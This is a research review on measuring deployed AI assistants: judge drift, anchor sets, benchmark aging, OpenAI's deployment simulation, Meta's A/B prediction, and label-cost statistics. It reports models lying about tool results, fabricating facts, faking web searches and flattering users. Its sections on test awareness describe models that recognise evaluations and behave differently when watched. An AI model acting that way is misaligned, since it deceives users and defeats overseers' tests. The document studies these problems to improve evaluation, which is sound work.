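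The small changes between MiniMax releases may partly reflect the task, because a judge can choose the better of two answers without deciding what counts as good enough. On 57 of Guo's papers, the two Opus versions gave fairly similar rankings (a correlation of 0.73), but the shares they rated acceptable differed by 44 percentage points. Comparing two versions of an assistant side by side should therefore be safer than tracking a pass rate across a change of judge. Rankings can still change, though, as when Zhang and Yang replaced Qwen 3.5 with 3.6 and 37% of the top-rated proposals changed.

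Zhang and Yang recommend a different response for each kind of shift. If the new judge scores everything higher or lower but keeps the answers in the same order, the team can convert the old scores. If the order changes, no conversion will work, and the team has to rescore the old answers or keep the old judge. If the new judge no longer separates good work from bad, the team shouldn't use it. For example, Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of 300 proposals the same score, despite writing specific comments on each. Zhang and Yang suggest checking for all three problems with about 200 judge calls before switching judges.

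A judge can change without the team knowing, so the team can't always plan for the change. *QuantiBias* (Ferrara, 2026) used Gemini and Claude to judge whether compressed models endorsed stereotypes. When the two judges rescored 150 answers a day later, Gemini dropped 24 of its 75 "endorse" labels and added none, while Claude kept all of its own. The likely cause was that the program that sent requests to Gemini had updated itself overnight and now put about 520 extra tokens before each prompt.

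Even a model version identified by its date may change. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes an experiment with a dated version of GPT-4o that gave opposite results in May and June 2026. The paper attributes the reversal to a silent update, but this is inferred from one case with eight runs each month.

In *LLJ Cards*, Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) advise recording the judge's model family, version, settings and access date. Ferrara's experience suggests also recording the version of the software that calls the judge. The team should also save every score with its answer, since the judge may later become unavailable. A provider withdrew access to Claude Sonnet 4 partway through Sunkavalli's study.

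Most of this evidence dates from the second half of 2026 and comes from stored papers, essays and proposals. Companies have published little about judge drift in live monitoring of their own assistants.

### Keeping a fixed set for the judge

Rescoring old answers explains a shift after someone has noticed it. To catch a change in the judge as it happens, Li proposes an anchor set, a fixed collection of answers that people have already scored. The judge rescores one anchor after every few live answers. The anchors and their human scores stay the same, so a lasting shift in the gap between the human scores and the judge's must come from the judge.

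Li treats each rescored anchor as a bet that the judge has changed. The bettor starts with 1 unit, and each result multiplies the total by

1 + *λ* (*q* − *g*)

Here *g* is the current gap between the judge's score and the human score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, *q* is the average gap at the start, and *λ* is the size of the bet, which can depend only on earlier results. This bet gains when the judge becomes harsher, and a mirror-image bet gains when it becomes more lenient. If the judge hasn't changed, the bets gain nothing on average, and each bet's total has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. Five qualities and two directions make ten bets, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 10%, however long the monitoring runs.

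Many teams instead apply an ordinary significance test to the latest ones each time a new score arrives. Every test is another chance of a false alarm. In Li's simulations, this method raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed.

When the live score and the anchors both trigger an alarm, Li's rule attributes the change to the judge if the anchors' alarm came first or within a set number of items after the live score's. If only the live score triggers an alarm, the rule attributes the change to the "system", which includes both the questions and the assistant. The team still needs weighting to tell those two apart.

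Li tested the method by replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash partway through streams of 1,200 answers. When it used 200 anchors and rescored one at every fifth position, the method detected the change in all 60 runs on assistant replies and in 50 of 60 on summaries. When it used 50 anchors and rescored one at every twentieth position, it detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs on each type of text.

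With too few anchors, the method can mistake a change in the judge for a change in the assistant. When Li simulated a much harsher judge on the assistant replies, the smaller anchor set reacted so slowly that the method made this mistake in 48 of 60 runs. It never did so with the larger set. But when the judge and the assistant change together, the rule attributes the change to the judge by design, so an alarm about the judge doesn't rule out a change in the assistant.

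Sunkavalli's essays provide a rougher estimate of how many anchors are needed. Rescoring 20 essays was usually enough to detect four of the five version changes, but detecting the smallest, a 19-point shift, required about 100. A correction based on 100 human-scored essays removed the false 133-point decline on average, though individual corrections were typically off by about 7 points.

The shift on the anchors may not match the shift in live scores. Suppose the laptop maker's anchors are 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones. The old judge passes 95 and 30 of them, and the new judge passes 95 and 15. The anchor pass rate drops by 7.5 points, compared with 1.5 points on April's live answers, because far more of the anchors are wrong. The team shouldn't add 7.5 points back to the live score. It can use the anchors to estimate *s* and *f*, and then work out May's accuracy:

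*a* = (pass rate − *f*) / (*s* − *f*) = (0.83 − 0.15) / (0.95 − 0.15) = 0.85

This estimate is imprecise because the anchors include only 100 right answers. The 95% confidence interval for *s* runs from about 89% to 98%, and that uncertainty alone puts the accuracy anywhere between 82% and 92%. An anchor set of this size is more useful for detecting a change in the judge than for measuring the assistant's accuracy.

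Zhang and Yang found such mismatches in practice. Gemma 4 was 0.30 standard deviations stricter than Gemma 3 on their anchors but only 0.11 on a larger set, where the difference could have been due to chance. The anchors understated the shift from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, which was 0.45 on the anchors and 0.73 on the larger set.

Anchors also can't show that an unchanged judge is bad at grading a new kind of question. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, count this as judge drift too, because the judge's agreement with people falls as the conversations change. In experiments with German and English shopping conversations, they restored some of the lost agreement by repeatedly revising the judge's prompt, but no single method or schedule worked best everywhere. They also assumed human ratings for every conversation, which a live service wouldn't have. The laptop maker would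 need experts to label at least some of May's trade-in questions.

### When users become harder to please

Teams that rely on ratings or complaints have the same problem with human judges. On the public website Chatbot Arena, people compare answers from two unnamed models and pick the better one, call a tie or say that both are bad. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions were fixed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, compared with an overall average share of 17.1%.

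The voters' preferences between the models stayed steadier. In 2024, the stronger model won the same share of the votes that picked a winner. Individual voters became harsher over time, and newcomers were harsher from their first recorded vote. This suggests people came to expect more as AI improved. Harder questions could also explain part of the rise, and the researchers couldn't rule this out because they had labels for the questions but not their text. But "both are bad" votes also rose by 1.30 points a month on easy, single-message English prompts.

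Chen and colleagues removed most of the drift by measuring it on other models. For each model, they estimated the monthly change from pairs that didn't include that model, then subtracted it from the model's results. This reduced the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. A company could do something similar by having people rate a few answers from an unchanged old version of its assistant each month. If ratings of the old version fall as fast as ratings of the current one, the raters' standards have probably risen.

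### How fixed benchmarks age

An anchor set is a small fixed benchmark that tests the judge. A larger fixed benchmark can test the assistant in the same way. *The Moving Target* (2026) compared successive generations of open-source chat models on trustworthiness benchmarks. Scores changed by an average of 8.0 percentage points between generations, whereas chance alone would produce changes of about 2 points under simple assumptions, and 47.5% of the changes were for the worse. If an LLM judge grades the benchmark, however, the team also has to hold the judge constant.

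Reference answers go out of date when the laptop maker changes its warranty terms. The team can search the rationales for the two-year rule to find every answer that depends on it. Expert opinion can shift even when no rule has changed. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), 63 researchers gave 7,938 ratings of research ideas in two rounds that included the same control idea, and their ratings of that idea drifted between the rounds.

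Questions can also leak into a model's training data, so that it recalls an answer instead of working it out. Guo gave Claude Opus 5.5 only the titles of papers that the conference had already accepted or rejected. The model named a first author for 27 of them and was right every time. Memorization may affect verdicts, since Opus 4.6 accepted all 11 decided papers that it claimed to recognize, compared with 5 expected. But it also claimed to recognize papers that first appeared months after its release, so such claims are poor evidence of a leak. Public material also doesn't always show signs of having been memorized. Sunkavalli found none in 22 tests of judges on essays from two public collections.

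Anchors can also leak into a judge's training data. Zhang and Yang found that Qwen 3.6 recognized 29% of their proposals and Qwen 3.5 recognized 12%. When scores shift between two judges, part of the shift may come from the newer judge having seen more of the anchors in training.

A benchmark also becomes less useful as scores approach the maximum. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) examined 60 benchmarks for saturation, the point at which they no longer reliably separate the leading models. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), that study found 29 to be highly or very highly saturated, 14 of them very highly. Keeping the test questions private made little difference. The original study calls age a strong predictor of saturation, but the reported rates, 54.5% for benchmarks more than five years old and 42.9% for those under two, don't differ significantly. A saturated benchmark can still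 reveal a decline. If the assistant passes 98 of 100 questions, only two can show an improvement, but a faulty update could still make it fail many of the others.

Finally, the benchmark's questions may stop resembling what customers ask, a risk that Dussert describes but doesn't measure. In the laptop maker's case, the assistant would still score 90% in May on a benchmark with April's mix, but it scored 85% on the questions customers were asking. The team can correct this by weighting the benchmark's results to May's mix, as long as the benchmark contains enough questions of each type.

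Weighting can't help if the benchmark lacks a kind of task. Ferrara tested a model compressed to about one bit per weight. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about bias was 7.7 points lower than the original's. When asked to continue an article that opened with a stereotype, the compressed model challenged the stereotype or declined to continue in a share of answers 28.4 points lower than the original's.

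## How well tests before release predict behaviour in use

A team worried that its test questions leave out some kind of task can replay real conversations instead. Suppose a customer has asked a laptop maker's assistant about her cracked hinge. The team removes the current version's answer, has the new version write its own, and grades it. The team repeats this over a random sample of conversations and uses the share of bad replies to forecast how often the new version will fail after release. OpenAI has compared such forecasts with later live results, and Meta has done the same for predictions of user engagement.

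### Replaying conversations with a new model

OpenAI published its method, deployment simulation, in June 2026. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and remove the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to live use.
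3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, freeze the grading instructions, and count how often each kind occurs. These rates are the forecasts.
5. After release, grade the new model's live replies with the same instructions and compare the rates.

The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and none included file attachments or came from business accounts. GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies for 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven covered harmful content, such as harassment, and most of the others covered dishonesty, such as inventing the result of a tool call.

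Williams and colleagues compared the forecasts with two simpler ones. For the first, they used OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a collection of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. For the second, they assumed that each behaviour would be as common as it was with the previous model.

### Predicting the direction and size of a change

The Challenging Prompts cover nine of the harmful-content categories. Across three releases, live rates in these categories changed at least 1.5-fold in 13 cases. Deployment simulation predicted the direction of change in 12 of them (92%), and the Challenging Prompts did so in seven (54%). When smaller changes are included, deployment simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the Challenging Prompts in 16.

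Three of the prompts' six misses were on extremism. The unsafe rate on the prompts was 0.0% for every model, so they predicted no change each time, while the live rate rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 replies between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. This is a weakness, but it affects only one category. Excluding extremism, deployment simulation was right in nine of ten cases and the prompts in seven.

Forecasting the rate itself was harder. The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

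| Behaviour | Live rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Live rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools was very accurate, whereas assuming no change would have been wrong by a factor of three. The forecast was least accurate for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic but behaves as if it had searched the web. The live rate was 21 times the forecast, but only about three times GPT-5.2's rate.

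Across all 20 categories, deployment simulation predicted rates no better than assuming they would stay the same. Its predictions were closer in 11 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (*p* = 0.66). It was closer in eight of the 11 categories where rates changed at least 1.5-fold, but in only three of the nine where they changed less. Many rates had hardly changed, so the method's errors were larger than the changes it was meant to predict. A team can't use the method only for large changes, because it doesn't know before release which rates will change that much.

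The forecasts were closer to the live results than those from the Challenging Prompts in six of nine categories. A test of the difference gave *p* = 0.047, but the researchers don't treat the result as confirmation because they corrected a mistake in the Challenging Prompts forecasts after seeing the live results. They also replaced their original forecasts on 20 April 2026, after GPT-5.4's release, because they had made the simulation more realistic. Nobody on the team looked at the live results until the next day, so the final forecasts were still blind.

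The typical forecasting error was modest. OpenAI's research summary, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), gives a median of 1.5-fold, so a true rate of 10 might be forecast as 15 or 6.7.

Williams and colleagues also found that an automated search for unlisted misbehaviour in simulated replies would have revealed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared. They ran this test after the release, and it involved only one fairly common behaviour. Rare failures are much harder to find. OpenAI says its experiments couldn't be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages.

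### The environment and the traffic

A forecast can fail because the simulated environment differs from the live one, or because users ask the new model different things. To separate these causes, Williams's team also had GPT-5.4 replay its own live conversations.

| Comparison | What stays the same | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 replaying its own conversations, and GPT-5.4 live | Model and traffic | Error from the environment |
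| GPT-5.4 replaying GPT-5.2's conversations, and GPT-5.4 replaying its own | Model and environment | Error from the traffic |

The test environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst miss would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. The researchers suspect that the main fault was in the software they used to generate replies, which differed from the live service's. They have since fixed this. A support team could make a similar mistake if it tested its assistant on a copy of the warranty database that lacked refurbished laptops.

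Even a perfect simulation would have to predict a misbehaviour rate that changes while the model is in use. For the typical category, the rate varied more during one model's time in use than between one model and the next. Only the categories with the largest swings showed the opposite pattern. OpenAI also changed its system prompts during these periods, so users may not have caused all of the variation. This variation suggests that it is better to replay the most recent conversations, and it makes one week's live rate an unreliable standard for judging a forecast.

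Assistants that act through tools are harder to simulate. An unreleased model with access to real systems could do the damage that the test is meant to predict, so OpenAI had another language model generate the tools' responses. It tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by its employees. A judge model compared a real continuation with a simulated one and had to pick the real one. At first, it wrongly picked the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to chance, when the simulator also had the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

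Less realistic simulations can still catch obvious faults. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank tests customer-service agents in simulation before evaluating them with real customers. A batch of 100 simulated conversations takes less than ten minutes. The tests caught failed tool calls and a server that lacked the software to read tool calls. Nubank doesn't expect the simulation to reproduce live use perfectly, and it bases release decisions on results with real customers.

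### Public conversations in place of private ones

Outside auditors can't replay ChatGPT's private conversations, so OpenAI tested a public substitute called WildChat, a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish their conversations. Williams and colleagues had three newer models reply to 100,000 of these conversations. The average prediction error was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for recent private conversations. In 63.9% of comparisons, the WildChat results correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less, whereas guessing would be right about half the time.

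*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five models. Compared with the other categories, prediction errors were about 37 times as large in the six most closely tied to tool use, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. WildChat contains little work of this kind. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting.

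Auditors usually can't see a model's private reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader, the average forecasting error for the dishonesty categories rose only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, but forecasts of concealed uncertainty became much worse.

They also used WildChat to rank 15 models from four companies. For the 11 models that could be compared, the ranking almost matched one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes scenarios (a rank correlation of 0.97). Artificial tests may therefore rank models well even if they can't predict how often a failure will happen. Sheahan and Carroll warn that both rankings may mostly reflect general quality, such as how often a model makes things up, rather than how it behaves when the stakes are high.

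### Tests that look like tests

Replaying real conversations also makes it harder for a model to recognise a test. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from live use. It labelled 98.9 to 100% of transcripts from traditional tests as tests, depending on the group of tests, compared with 5.38% of live conversations and 5.12% of simulated ones. It relied largely on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py. The live conversations it mistook for tests were mostly from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

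This shows that GPT-5.2 could recognise the tests when asked, but not that it was thinking about being tested as it answered. The possibility that someone might be testing its alignment came up in its written reasoning in 1.2 to 26.8% of replies in two groups of alignment tests. It came up in no replies in the ability tests, 0.018% of live replies and 0.007% of simulated ones.

GPT-5.2 may have easily mistaken the simulation for live use because it was continuing conversations it had already taken part in. Results were worse for a newer model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in a simulation with 54,218 internal coding tasks, the model's reasoning showed awareness of a test 9.6% of the time, compared with 2.8% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. Several models had produced the original sessions, so the gap between those sessions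 and the simulation may partly reflect differences between models.

Such awareness makes good results harder to interpret. Astra had 34 serious flags for misbehaviour in the simulation, while Sol had 73. Astra still did better when OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model had mentioned a test, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Apollo Research, which tested Astra separately, found that the model stated it was being tested in 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning setting. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way, because Astra showed so much awareness and the testing lasted only three days.

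### Does awareness change behaviour?

A model that recognises a test distorts the result only if it then behaves differently. This is hard to check, partly because what a model says about tests is a poor measure of what it recognises. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of two Claude models by the UK AI Security Institute. When asked afterwards whether it had been in a test, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests, and the newer Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. But Opus 4.5 raised the subject unprompted in 11.0% of cases, and Opus 4.6 did so in only 2.3%.

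Donnelly's team trained a version of Qwen3.5-27B to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it classified a prompt as a test, without discussing this in its reasoning. The symbol appeared on 99.7% of answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but on only 5.0% of answers to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. With a system prompt that identified the conversation as an evaluation, the HarmBench figure rose to 94.3%. The researchers also tried three families of methods for predicting the symbol from the model's internal activity. None consistently beat chance, so a team can't yet rely on such methods to detect when a model classifies a prompt as a test without mentioning it.

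A model's behaviour can depend on whether it recognises a test, even when it doesn't mention the test. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams used models trained to write code with more type hints (notes on what kind of data a variable holds) when a task looked like a test. After they removed every detected mention of testing from the models' reasoning, the gap in type hint use between tests and apparent live use was still 7.0% for one model and 65.3% for another. This shows that the difference can persist without those mentions, but because the researchers trained it into the models, it doesn't show that ordinary models have it.

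In earlier experiments on ordinary models, altering internal activity associated with awareness of being tested changed how often the models refused harmful requests. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, give a reason to doubt that awareness alone explains those changes. They identified the 5,000 neurons (single units in the network) whose activity differed most when QwQ-32B wrote about being in a test. Holding these neurons at their usual level almost eliminated such remarks and made the model refuse less often.

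But suppressing the neurons reduced refusals even in replies that wouldn't have mentioned a test. Losing the remarks about being tested explained only 4 to 10% of the drop. When Feng and colleagues preserved the part of the neurons' output that contributes directly to refusal, the drop shrank by about half. The neurons therefore contribute to both test awareness and refusal, so an experimenter who suppresses awareness may also be suppressing refusal.

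The effect may also depend on what the model thinks the test is for. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) separates two kinds of remark about being tested in Qwen3-32B's reasoning. The model was more likely to comply with a request when it treated the situation as a test of its abilities, and less likely to comply when it made the other kind of remark. A single awareness rate combines the two kinds and can hide both effects.

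Most of this research concerns harmful requests or specially trained models. It does not show whether an assistant would answer a warranty question differently because it recognised a test. The laptop maker could check by asking the same question in exam format and in a customer's words, attaching the same record each time, and comparing the verdicts.

### Predicting A/B tests at Meta

Meta had more versions of its assistant than it could A/B test. In September 2026, *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* reported how well an automated score computed beforehand agreed with the results of 27 A/B tests, which gave 489 comparisons between a new version and the one in use.

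Each version is scored on its replies to the same 4,832 conversations, which Meta's researchers have cut off at a user's message. A classifier estimates from each reply how likely the user is to come back within six hours. The calibration step then uses a formula fitted to past experiments to convert the difference between two versions' average scores into a predicted change in engagement over seven days.

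The researchers describe three layers of alignment that such a prediction needs:

- **Label and outcome.** The behaviour that the classifier learns to predict, here a return within six hours, has to represent the outcome that the A/B test measures.
- **Scorer and behaviour.** The classifier has to respond to real differences between assistants' replies, including replies unlike those it learned from.
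- **Test set and experiment.** The chosen conversations, the averaging and the calibration have to preserve the differences that appear among live users.

A later layer can't correct a fault in an earlier one. If people return mainly because the first answer failed, choosing better test conversations won't make the score measure satisfaction. Meta tested whether the layers together predicted the results of its experiments, but not whether the first two layers were sound.

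The main test used 113 comparisons from eight experiments that began after the researchers had frozen the formula. The score made a "call" when it predicted a rise or fall and its margin of error excluded zero. A call was correct if the A/B test found a statistically significant change in the same direction. The calibrated score made 75 calls, of which 58 were correct, and the A/B tests found 68 significant changes. Precision is the share of calls that were correct, 58 / 75 = 77.3%. Recall is the share of significant changes that the score correctly called, 58 / 68 = 85.3%. F1 combines the two:

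F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 81.1%

| Comparisons | Score | Calls | Significant changes | Correct calls | Calls in the wrong direction | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 113 | Uncalibrated | 72 | 68 | 24 | 31 | 34.3% |
| All 113 | Calibrated | 75 | 68 | 58 | 0 | 81.1% |
| 35 between capability tiers | Uncalibrated | 32 | 35 | 1 | 31 | 3.0% |
| 35 between capability tiers | Calibrated | 33 | 35 | 33 | 0 | 97.1% |
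| 78 within one tier | Uncalibrated | 40 | 33 | 23 | 0 | 63.0% |
| 78 within one tier | Calibrated | 42 | 33 | 25 | 0 | 66.7% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from comparisons between models in different capability tiers, a rough ranking that Meta assigned before testing. In these comparisons, the uncalibrated score almost always got the direction wrong, and the formula corrected this by accounting for the tier. In an earlier batch of 90 comparisons, the tier alone, which a team knows without grading any replies, reached an F1 of 97.8% using the full formula's margins of error.

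Within a tier, calibration added 3.7 points, and the plausible range for that gain includes zero. Comparisons within a tier matter most to Meta, which uses the score to choose between training versions of a model and between system prompts. The score still has some value there, since none of its 42 calls was in the wrong direction, but 17 were for changes that the A/B tests didn't confirm. The researchers computed every prediction before its experiment began, but decided how to analyse the results, including the split by tier, after seeing them.

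Quality scores may be a poor guide to engagement. On 157 comparisons, the calibrated score had an F1 of 72.4%, while the best of five other evaluators in use at Meta, a mix of model-based judges and rule-based checks, reached 46.7%. Those evaluators could still be good judges of quality, since even one that identified every wrong answer might fail to predict whether people come back.

OpenAI and Meta got different results when they simulated more of each conversation. At OpenAI, Williams and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement in early experiments and kept to a single reply. At Meta, simulating three further turns in 250 carefully chosen conversations gave an F1 of 79.8%, compared with 77.6% from scoring one reply in each of 5,000 conversations. However, Meta picked the best setup using the same data, and a broader comparison was inconclusive.

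### When one automated score predicts another

OpenAI used the same automated graders before and after release. This was a sensible way to test the simulation, because changing graders would have introduced other differences, but it means that the graders' errors can cancel out. If a new model invents tool results in 400 of every 100,000 replies, and the grader catches a quarter of them both before and after release, the forecast and the measured live rate will both be 100 per 100,000. The forecast will look perfect, although the true rate is four times as high. OpenAI had checked its graders in earlier work, but the agreement between forecasts and live rates adds no evidence that the graders are accurate.

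The 20 categories also leave out ordinary mistakes. A reply counts as a fabricated fact only if the model's reasoning indicates that it knew the information was untrue. If the laptop maker's assistant mistakenly gave the warranty as three years, its answer would probably fit none of the categories. A new model could make this mistake more often without raising any of the forecast rates. The graders look for signs of dishonesty in the model's reasoning and do not check whether the reasoning justifies the answer.

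Meta's target, whether a customer returns within six hours, is less closely tied to correctness. She may return because the first answer helped her, or because it was wrong and she has to ask again. The researchers acknowledge that their label doesn't distinguish these cases and that engagement is not the same as users' welfare. The flattering version of GPT-4o had done better in OpenAI's A/B tests, so a score that predicted those results perfectly would also have ranked it higher.

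Neither study tested a benchmark with expert answers and rationales. The Challenging Prompts come closest, but OpenAI chose them because earlier models had failed on them, so they were never meant to measure how common a failure is. Poor forecasts based on them don't show how well a benchmark of typical customer questions would predict behaviour in use, especially if the team weighted it to match live traffic.

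The laptop maker could find out by predicting its assistant's accuracy from both the benchmark and a replay of recent conversations. After release, experts would grade a random sample of live replies and some of the replayed ones, without knowing which were which. The maker could then compare the experts' pass rates for the two groups to see whether the replay had predicted live accuracy, and check the judge's verdicts against the experts' on the same replies to see whether the judge had measured accuracy.

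## Cost, and how many expert labels are enough

Having an expert assess a reply costs far more than scoring it with a program, so a team needs to know how few expert labels are enough. Experts write and update the rationales for a fixed benchmark, and check the scoring program when live replies are scored.

### What a verdict costs

*On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026) lists prices for five models used as judges. GPT-5.4 cost $2.50 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, and GPT-5.4 mini cost $0.75 and $4.50. Suppose the laptop maker's judge reads 3,000 tokens (the conversation, the logged records and the warranty policy) and writes 300 tokens of reasons. An expert takes 20 minutes per conversation, according to *Counsel*, at an assumed rate of $60 an hour.

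| | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini | One expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| One conversation | $0.012 | $0.0036 | $20 |
| A sample of 1,000 | $12 | $3.60 | $20,000 |
| A day's 20,000 conversations | $240 | $72 | $400,000 |

These figures are rough. An expert might check a simple warranty question in five minutes, and a judge that reasons at length would write many more tokens than Lail and Markham's, which had reasoning turned off. But even if the team has experts read only 100 of the 1,000 sampled conversations, the experts' time costs $2,000, while the judge costs $12.

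Judges are also cheap to improve. Lail and Markham gave each judge four replies to a request and counted how often it gave the best one the highest score. GPT-5.4 did so 71.7% of the time when it scored each reply once, and 81.5% when they averaged eight scores per reply. GPT-5.4 mini also reached 81.5%, at about a quarter of the cost, with eight scores and one extra sentence about what mattered in that type of task.

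Averaging a judge's scores reduces their random variation, but not the mistakes the judge makes every time. Different judges often share those mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine models gave about as much information as two independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Adding judges is therefore a poor substitute for expert checks.

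A fixed benchmark is cheap to run once it exists. El Kady, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Efficient Responsible-AI Evaluation*, measured the electricity that three open models used to answer about 2,000 questions on social bias. Each run took between 0.18 and 0.75 kilowatt-hours, and using half the questions roughly halved this. Cutting further made the result depend more on which questions remained. In one case, the standard deviation of accuracy across subsets was 0.8 percentage points with half the questions and 2.9 points with an eighth.

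Most of the benchmark's cost therefore comes from writing and maintaining it. If 100 rationales take an hour each, they cost the laptop maker $6,000 at the assumed rate. A rationale used for twelve monthly releases takes five minutes of expert time per release, but a change in the warranty terms could make many rationales outdated at once.

### Why rare errors are hard to count

Suppose 3% of the assistant's answers are wrong. The judge flags 80% of the wrong answers (its sensitivity) and clears 95% of the right ones (its specificity). In 2,000 conversations, it flags 48 of the 60 wrong answers and 97 of the 1,940 right ones. It therefore flags 145 answers, or 7.25% of the total, but only about a third of those are wrong.

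The flags still help experts find errors. An expert who reads all 145 flagged conversations finds 48 errors, while one who reads 145 at random would find about four. But the team has to correct the flagged rate, because it is more than twice the error rate.

If *e* is the error rate, the flagged rate *r* is

*r* = *e* × sensitivity + (1 − *e*) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms that contain *e* gives

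*r* = (1 − specificity) + *e* × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

and therefore

*e* = (*r* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the same correction that recovered May's accuracy from the pass rate, written for errors instead of right answers. Statisticians call it the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on screening tests. In this example it gives the true error rate, (0.0725 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0225 / 0.75 = 3%.

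When errors are rare, a small mistake about the judge's specificity has a large effect on the estimated error rate. If the judge clears only 93% of right answers, it flags 0.03 × 80% + 0.97 × 7% = 9.19% of conversations. A team that still assumes 95% specificity will calculate an error rate of 0.0419 / 0.75 = 5.6%, nearly twice the true rate of 3%.

Ruling out such a mistake takes many labels. If experts label 200 answers as right and the judge clears 190 of them, the 95% confidence interval for specificity runs from about 91% to 97%. With a flagged rate of 7.25%, the estimated error rate is almost 6% at the upper end of that interval and negative at the lower end.

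The corrected rate can be negative when the judge flags a smaller share of cases than its estimated false-alarm rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether two reviewers' comments on a scientific paper were similar. The model's specificity was 96.8%, which means a false-alarm rate of 3.2%, so the researchers set the corrected rate to zero whenever the model labelled fewer than 3.2% of pairs as similar.

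### Correcting by the judge's average error

Experts could instead count the errors without a judge. To measure a 3% error rate to within one percentage point either way, with 95% confidence, they would need to read about

1.96² × 0.03 × 0.97 / 0.01² ≈ 1,120

randomly chosen conversations. At 20 minutes each, that is over 370 hours of work.

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) is meant to reduce the number of expert labels needed. It averages the judge's scores over many conversations, then subtracts the judge's average error on a few that experts have labelled. Suppose the judge flags 7.25% of 20,000 conversations as containing wrong answers. Experts read 400 of them, chosen at random, and find wrong answers in 13 (3.25%), while the judge flags 30 of the same 400 (7.5%). The judge's rate is 4.25 points too high on this sample, so the estimate for all 20,000 is 7.25% − 4.25% = 3%. The team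 doesn't need to estimate the judge's sensitivity or specificity separately.

In this basic form, PPI can be less precise than the experts' labels alone, because a judge with many false alarms adds noise. A later version, PPI++, gives the judge a weight *λ*:

estimate = experts' rate + *λ* × (judge's rate on all conversations − judge's rate on labelled ones)

A weight of 1 gives the basic method, and a weight of 0 leaves the judge out. The best weight in this example is about 0.32, which gives 3.25% + 0.32 × (7.25% − 7.5%) = 3.17%.

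With the best weight and many unlabelled conversations, the saving depends on *ρ*, the correlation between the judge's scores and the experts':

labels needed = labels needed without a judge × (1 − *ρ*²)

For example, a correlation of 0.6 cuts the labels needed by 36%, from 1,000 to 640. The laptop maker's judge agrees with experts on 94.6% of conversations, but most of that agreement is on right answers, so its correlation with them is only 0.49 and it cuts the labels needed by 24%. The table shows how many randomly chosen conversations experts would have to label for the same margin of one point, if the number of judge scores were unlimited.

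| Method | Expert labels needed |
|---|---|
| Experts alone | 1,120 |
| Correction using sensitivity and specificity | 3,470 |
| PPI with full weight on the judge | 2,020 |
| PPI with the best weight | 850 |

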